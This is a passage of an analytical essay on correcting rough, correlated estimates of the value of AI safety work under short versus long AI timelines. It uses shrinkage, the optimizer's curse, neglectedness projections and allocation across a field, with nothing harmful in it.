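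Taylor values the future three to five times as highly as MacAskill does, depending on the world, yet their ratios of 1.29 and 1.54 differ by only about 20%. Almost all their disagreement about the value of the future comes from the third row. MacAskill gives some weight to the idea that "good enough" values are rare, and that perhaps only people already sympathetic to a broadly utilitarian outlook have them. His figures in that row are lower than Taylor's by factors of 3.6 in 2027, 3.3 in 2035 and 4.0 in 2045. Because these factors are similar, they nearly cancel in the ratio of one world's value to another's.

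On a logarithmic scale, each estimate is the true value plus a shared error plus an error particular to that world. Subtracting one world's logarithm from another's removes the shared part. If each level has error spread σ, and the errors in two worlds have correlation ρ, the error spread of the ratio is

σ × √(2(1 − ρ))

Suppose each level is uncertain by a factor of 4. If the errors are independent, the ratio is uncertain by a factor of about 7, which is worse than either level alone. If the errors have a correlation of 0.95, the ratio is uncertain by a factor of only about 1.55. The ratio is less uncertain than the levels whenever the correlation exceeds 0.5.

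Whether the future is worth 0.27 or 0.068 therefore makes little difference to the choice between timelines, but it does affect the choice between kinds of work. On MacAskill's figures, preventing a takeover secures a future that is probably far from the best, which leaves more reason to work on improving it.

Other errors remain in the ratios. Taylor assumes about a 50% chance of extreme concentration of power if China gains a decisive advantage over every rival. She also assumes that the chance of such an advantage rises from 10% on short timelines to 50% on long ones. Lowering the chance of extreme concentration from 50% to 20% raises the estimate in the first row by about 4% for 2027 but by about 21% for 2045. An error about China therefore remains in any comparison that includes a long timeline.

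### Two people who worked together

It would be natural to take comfort from two analysts who agree so closely on a ratio. If their errors were independent, the gap between 1.29 and 1.54 would suggest that each ratio is uncertain by a factor of only about 1.13. (A spread calculated from two figures is itself very unreliable.) But a disagreement reveals only the errors that people don't share:

| Correlation between their errors | Error factor implied by the same gap |
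|---|---|
| 0 | 1.13 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 |
| 0.8 | 1.32 |
| 0.95 | 1.75 |

The correlation here is between two people's errors about the same ratio, so when it is high, their agreement is less informative. A high correlation between worlds, by contrast, makes one person's ratio more accurate.

Taylor's and MacAskill's estimates probably have a good deal in common. They used the same four tests, with the same definitions, and considered many of the same points about China and the speed of AI progress. In his notes on the last test, MacAskill credits Taylor with the argument that a state may need tight control over information to survive a flood of AI-made ideas. Both also left out a fifth factor, the chance of reaching a near-best future once humanity has passed the four tests, by assuming it is the same in all three worlds. If that chance were a quarter lower in 2035 than in 2027, Taylor's ratio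 would drop just below 1, and readers could not detect this from the two sets of figures.

Statisticians have studied how little such agreement adds. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a group of dependent sources is worth a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limit tends to be "remarkably low". Fernandes (2024), in *Combining Combined Forecasts*, gives the formula for n equally good experts whose errors have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

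(σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

If each expert's error has variance σ² and any two experts' errors have correlation ρ, the variance of their average error never falls below ρσ², however many experts are added. With a correlation of 0.8, averaging two experts reduces the variance only as much as averaging about 1.1 independent ones would, and averaging a thousand is equivalent to averaging fewer than 1.25.

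Fernandes mainly studies experts who talk before they report. In his model, each expert makes a forecast, sees the forecasts of some colleagues, and reports the average of those and their own. If three experts start with forecasts of 1, 5 and 3, the average is 3. Depending on who talks to whom, they might instead report 3, 3 and 4, which average 3.3, or 2, 3 and 3, which average 2.7. Whoever collects the reports unknowingly gives some of the original forecasts extra weight. The distortion is largest when everyone talks to one central figure, and smallest when all the experts have the same number of contacts.

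Discussion also brings published estimates closer together than the original forecasts were. If two analysts share everything and each adopts the average, their published figures will be identical, but their error will have fallen by at most 29%. Working together presumably improved both Taylor's and MacAskill's figures. Still, a third estimate, from someone who chose their own tests before reading the note, would be more useful to a planner than the agreement between these two.

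### Estimating again on another day

Taylor and MacAskill don't claim much precision. Taylor calls several of her figures "illegible guesses", and they say the same exercise on another day could easily have put the short world first. We can use that remark to estimate roughly the spread of the errors in their figures.

Their average ratio for 2035 over 2027 is about 1.41. Suppose "easily" means a one in four chance that a repeat would come out below 1. A quarter of a normal distribution lies more than 0.67 standard deviations below the mean, so the difference between the first estimate and a repeat has a standard deviation of ln 1.41/0.67, or about 0.51, on a log scale. Both estimates contain noise, so the standard deviation of the noise in each is smaller by a factor of √2, or about 0.36, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.4 in the ratio.

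Repeating an exercise reveals only the part of the error that changes from day to day. *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments* (van Dolder and van den Assem, 2018) measured that part in nearly 1.2 million guesses. A Dutch casino chain invited visitors to guess how many small objects filled a giant champagne glass, for a prize of €100,000, and many visitors guessed more than once. Each person's guesses scattered around a personal bias, and the variance of those biases was about twice the variance of the scatter. Averaging any number of guesses from one person was barely better than averaging single guesses from two people.

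The crowd as a whole was wrong too. The geometric mean of its guesses was 19% too low in the first year, 32% too low in the second and 86% too high in the third. The ordinary mean was at least 346% too high every year, because the guesses were spread symmetrically only on a logarithmic scale. Asking the same person again, or asking someone else, doesn't reveal an error that everybody makes.

If leverage estimates behave like guesses about champagne glasses, which is a large assumption, the variance of one person's error is three times the variance of the noise, even before counting any error that everybody shares. The error factor for the ratio then rises from 1.4 to about 1.9. With a prior centred on 1 and uncertain by a factor of 2, the estimate gets a weight of 0.55, and the ratio shrinks from 1.41 to about 1.21. Someone working to prevent takeover would then need to reduce risk by only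 21% more in 2027 than in 2035, instead of 41% more, to prefer the short world. The right figure is probably between the two, since the probabilities in the table already reflect careful thought.

Taylor and MacAskill could also improve their figures with little effort by making their estimates again later and averaging the two sets. In *Measuring the crowd within again*, Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014) had students answer eight general-knowledge questions twice. The average of the two answers was more accurate than either one, whether the second came immediately or three weeks later. In the casino data, averaging reduced the squared error by 16–18% for guesses made at the same time and by about 30% for guesses more than five weeks apart. Averaging doesn't remove a person's own bias, so a repeat estimate can't replace one from an independent analyst.

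Forethought's ratio also bears on Levin's multiplier. He describes leverage as how much a person's labour could reduce the risks in absolute terms, and neither of his two arguments concerns how good the future would be afterwards. If his 3 leaves that out, someone working to prevent takeover should divide it by the ratio for the value of the future:

- Uncorrected: 3 / 1.41 ≈ 2.1
- Corrected: 1.37 / 1.21 ≈ 1.1

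The match is only approximate, because Levin's periods differ from Forethought's scenarios and the survey may have asked about something broader. Still, the corrected figure is below 1.2, the threshold at which the advice about the master's degree reverses, so on these assumptions the student who wants to prevent takeover should narrowly prefer the degree.

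## Whether the corrections favour short or long timelines

Shrinkage cut Levin's multiplier for the years before 2029 from 3 to about 1.4, which weakened the case for planning for short timelines. But it also cut Forethought's ratio in favour of 2035 from 1.41 to about 1.21, which strengthened that case. Scepticism about rough estimates therefore doesn't always count against short timelines. The direction depends on which side of the prior each estimate lies and how rough it is.

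### When one world is easier to estimate

Delaney and Greenblatt both argue that people can foresee near-term conditions better than distant ones. If so, estimates of leverage in a short world may contain smaller errors and need less shrinkage. Suppose a planner estimates each world's leverage separately and has the same prior for both. Let V_S and V_L be the logarithms of the two estimates, w_S and w_L the weights they deserve, and m the prior mean. Using posterior medians, the logarithm of the corrected multiplier is

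w_S(V_S − m) − w_L(V_L − m)

which rearranges to

w_S(V_S − V_L) + (w_S − w_L)(V_L − m)

The first term is the estimated gap between the worlds after shrinkage. The second is zero if the two estimates are equally precise. If the short world's estimate is more precise, the second term favours the short world when the long world's estimate is above the prior, and favours the long world when that estimate is below the prior.

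Two invented cases show both effects. In each, the prior for a year's work has a median of 1 unit of good and is uncertain by a factor of 3. The estimate for the short-timelines world is uncertain by a factor of 2 and the estimate for the long-timelines world by a factor of 5, so these estimates get weights of 0.72 and 0.32. The corrected figures are posterior means.

| | Short world | Long world | Multiplier |
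|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1, estimates | 8 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Case 1, corrected | 5.3 | 3.1 | 1.7 |
| Case 2, estimates | 4 | 0.5 | 8 |
| Case 2, corrected | 3.2 | 1.2 | 2.6 |

In case 1, both estimates are high, and the long world's rougher estimate falls further. A planner who gives the short world a 40% chance needs a multiplier above 1.5 to favour it, and the correction switches the choice from the long world to the short one. In case 2, the long world's low estimate rises. A planner who gives the short world a 20% chance needs a multiplier above 4, and the correction switches the choice from the short world to the long one, even though the short world's estimate is still more precise.

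Arguments for planning for short timelines usually resemble case 2. People who make them think a year's work does unusually much good if timelines are short and rather little if they are long, because by then the field will be crowded and today's plans obsolete. Unpredictability can affect the estimate for long timelines in two ways. If nobody can foresee the 2040s, work aimed at them probably achieves less, which should lower the estimate. But the estimate is then also very uncertain, which is a reason to move it back up towards the prior.

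Estimates for short-timeline worlds aren't obviously much more precise, either. Someone can know who runs every leading AI company and still have little idea whether a safety paper will change what those people do. In Forethought's figures for the value of a future without takeover, Taylor and MacAskill differ by a factor of 4.8 for the 2027 world, 4.0 for 2035 and 3.3 for 2045. They disagree most about the nearest date, though two people's estimates of one component of leverage are weak evidence.

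A planner who thinks distant worlds are harder to estimate may also think their true leverage varies more. In case 1, if the prior for the long world is uncertain by a factor of 5 instead of 3, its posterior mean rises from 3.1 to 6.0 and it again ranks above the short world. Precision alone favours the short world only if the planner believes that distance increases estimation errors more than it increases real differences in leverage.

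### The size of the search

The optimizer's curse is fairly mild when an analyst compares a few broad periods. If estimates are typically off by a factor of 3, the highest estimate among three equally good periods will be about 2.5 times too high. An analyst who looks for the best combination of ten target years, four threats and five kinds of work is comparing 200 options. The largest of 200 normal errors averages about 2.75 standard deviations, so the highest estimate would typically be about 20 times too high.

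However, few of those 200 errors would be independent. If each pair had a correlation of 0.8, the overestimate from selection would fall to a factor of about 4. But the errors might also cluster by date. An analyst who overrates the field's influence over AI companies in 2027 will overrate all 20 combinations of threat and work for that year. The analyst may then be impressed that so many options favour 2027, even though they all depend on the same mistaken assumption.

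### Who writes about each world

Readers mostly learn about leverage from people who have already chosen a timeline to work on. Suppose many people independently estimate the short world's multiplier, with errors of a factor of 3, and the true multiplier is 1. The 26% whose estimates exceed 2 move into short-timeline work and write about their reasons. The geometric average of their published estimates is about 3.9. Another 26% get estimates below one half, with a geometric average of about a quarter.

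If both groups published equally often, someone who read everything would get the right answer. But people who think the important work is twenty years away have less reason to write about it now, and some will choose another field. If only a quarter of them publish, the average published multiplier rises to about 2.3, even though nobody has been careless or dishonest.

People can end up working on short timelines because of evidence as well as luck. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, relay the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's account of a friend at Anthropic who expects AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months and cites inside information. People with evidence like that should be overrepresented among those who plan for 2027, so dismissing their views as a selection effect would mean ignoring that evidence.

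Their views are still not independent of one another. *Have we already lost?*, an essay from April 2026, argues that Anthropic now employs most of the field's safety talent, weighted by skill. Many of the best-informed people therefore share an employer and are exposed to the same evidence and incentives. A survey that includes people who never intended to publish an opinion would remove one source of selection, the choice to publish. The internal survey that Levin used did this to some extent, though its respondents had all chosen to work for the same funder.

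### Whether short worlds are still neglected

Neglectedness is the easiest part of a leverage multiplier to check, because we can count people and money but cannot observe how much a year of safety work would change the outcome in 2045. If each doubling of the field adds the same amount of good, an extra person's contribution is inversely proportional to the number of people already there. The neglectedness part of the multiplier is then the number of people working in the long world divided by the number in the short one.

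AI safety organisations had roughly 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025, which is growth of about 40% a year. These counts leave out some of the organisations' staff and many academics. The table projects the 2025 figure at three growth rates.

| Annual growth after 2025 | People in 2028 | People in 2035 | Multiplier from neglectedness, 2028 over 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,500 | 2,900 | 1.9 |
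| 25% | 2,100 | 10,200 | 4.8 |
| 40% | 3,000 | 31,800 | 10.5 |

Fast growth makes every future world less neglected, especially distant ones, so it raises the short world's multiplier. But three years of rapid growth don't show that it will last a decade. The result also depends on how quickly returns diminish. If an extra person's contribution falls only with the square root of the field's size, the 10.5 becomes 3.2. The table applies only to people who will do a fixed amount of work. Someone who recruits and trains others helps cause the growth, and has more time to benefit from it in a long world.

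Much more money is coming. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the price of its November stock market listing. The company also plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) values at around $70 billion. This money will go to global health, animal welfare and many other causes as well as AI safety.

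The windfall will also arrive late for a 2027 world. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until next spring, and Pollard quotes Kumar Garg, who runs a non-profit that matches funders with scientific projects, on how hard it is to put philanthropic money to use. Forethought expects a short world to lack talented people rather than money, because starting organisations and training researchers takes time. The windfall should therefore add far more effort to a 2035 world than to a 2027 one, which raises the short world's multiplier for someone who can start work now.

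For donors, it weakens Forethought's advice to focus on worlds nearer 2035, since many billions of other dollars may be available by then. But that money isn't certain to arrive. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, and points out that this depends on how investors value AI companies. A world with long timelines might follow a slump in AI investment, and much of the money would then never arrive. Such a world could be far more neglected than today's share prices suggest, so a donor who wants to help in it should avoid keeping everything in AI shares.

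Attention has changed faster than money. Delaney favoured short timelines partly because the world wasn't taking a near-term intelligence explosion very seriously. *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (Thompson, 2026) describes a "firestorm of attention" in September 2026, when a researcher resigned from Anthropic over safety fears and dozens of politicians called for new rules. By October, according to Hashim and Irwin, campaign groups that favour AI safety had become a major source of election money. The US government's new Super Intelligence Force had also commissioned a report on AI risks, including whether people can keep control of the models.

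Not all of this attention helps. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that the Trump administration has attacked the effective altruism movement for promoting AI "doom". Attention also doesn't immediately increase the number of people working on safety. In March, Olson (2026) suggested in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that everyone working on safety at the AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight. Forethought's 2027 world has no major US government investment in safety research, and commissioning a report doesn't change that.

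Levin's multipliers come from a 2024 survey, before any of this happened, so they are probably out of date, but it is hard to say in which direction. New attention makes the near term less neglected, while money that arrives after 2027 makes the later periods even less neglected. A planner can allow for this by treating the old figures as rougher. Suppose events since 2024 could have moved the true multiplier by a factor of 2 either way. The error factor for Levin's multiplier of 3 then rises from 3 to about 3.7. With a prior uncertain by a factor of 2, the corrected multiplier falls only from 1.4 to 1.3, because the estimate was already so rough.

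Neglectedness also varies between kinds of work, perhaps by more than it does between dates. *Best practices already exist*, an essay on AI safety strategy, describes AI safety advocacy as about a hundredth the size of climate advocacy. *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* argues that people who go into areas such as AI welfare or the concentration of power will generally do more good than additional technical safety researchers. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* is recruiting people to take on critical problems "that no one owns". All three promote the work they call neglected, so some overestimation is likely here too. But if they are even partly right, someone who spends months deciding whether to plan for 2027 or 2035 may be giving too little attention to the more important choice of what to work on.

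### Backing one world or several

Shrinkage is no reason to hedge or prefer safe bets, even when it cuts a planner's multiplier from 10 to 2. If the short-timelines world still ranks first after the correction, however narrowly, planning for it remains the best choice for a risk-neutral planner.

Splitting effort between options can reduce the planner's disappointment but also make the results worse. Suppose there are ten options, and the true values and the errors in the estimates both have a spread of 1. The option with the highest estimate is worth on average 1.09 more than the prior mean, while an even split between the top three is worth only 0.75 more. The split also reduces the planner's disappointment from 1.09 to 0.75, but only because the planner expected less to begin with.

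Diminishing returns are a better reason to spread effort, and they matter much more to a whole field than to one person. Suppose again that each doubling of effort adds the same amount of good, and let the multiplier describe two worlds that receive equal effort. The field then does the most good by dividing its people in proportion to each world's probability times its leverage. With a 20% chance of the short world, the results are:

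| Multiplier | Better world for one extra person, if both have equal effort | Best share of the field for the short world |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | short | 56% |
| 4 | tie | 50% |
| 2.1 | long | 34% |
| 1 | long | 20% |

A correction from 5 to 2.1 reverses the individual's choice but moves only about a fifth of the field. The individual's choice also depends on how others divide their effort. If 70% of the field already works on the short world, the next person does more good by preparing for the long one, even if the multiplier is 5. Delaney suggests finding out how much of the community's effort goes to each timeline, and a newcomer could learn more from that than from another rough estimate of leverage.

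If everybody follows the same published estimate, any error in it will misdirect all of them. A thousand people who each see a multiplier slightly above their threshold will all choose the short world. Someone who advises a field should therefore recommend dividing the effort according to people's circumstances. Delaney would have staff at AI companies and in important government posts concentrate on very short timelines, and people still at school on longer ones.

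The best way to divide work between short and long timelines over several years can be to concentrate on one of them now. A field of 1,000 people might expect the decisive period to come in either two years or ten. If everyone works on the two-year case first and it doesn't happen, they can switch and still put 8,000 person-years into the ten-year case. The two-year case can get at most 2,000. This favours starting with the two-year case, except where work for the ten-year case has to begin early, such as backing candidates for junior office.

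Some work is valuable in several worlds, which makes the choice of date less important. Delaney thinks US government policy matters on nearly all timelines, whereas policy work inside AI companies can pay off on very short ones and Chinese domestic policy matters more on longer ones. Suppose three projects would do the following amounts of good:

| Project | Short world | Long world |
|---|---|---|
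| Specialised for the short world | 10 | 1 |
| Specialised for the long world | 2 | 4 |
| Flexible | 5 | 3.5 |

The flexible project is the best choice for anyone who assigns the short world a probability between about 14% and 33%, a range that includes many published forecasts. At 50%, the short-world project is much better. The flexible project also has substantial estimated value in both worlds, so an error in either estimate matters less.

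Before committing years of work, a planner can try to improve the estimate that the decision depends on. The earlier planner gave the short world a 20% chance, and their estimated multiplier of 10 shrank to a median of 2.1. There is then about a 24% chance that the true multiplier is above the threshold of 4. A second independent estimate with the same error factor of 5 would have to exceed about 31 to lift the median above 4, which has only a 7% chance of happening. A better-grounded estimate, uncertain by a factor of 2, would have to exceed only about 6, which has an 18% chance. One careful study is therefore much more likely to change the plan than another quick guess.

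Planners tend to investigate the leading option first, but checking only that option creates a new bias. Its estimate will usually fall, and the runner-up may then take first place with an unexamined estimate that is also too high. Shrinking both estimates before investigating keeps planners from abandoning the better option just because they checked it.
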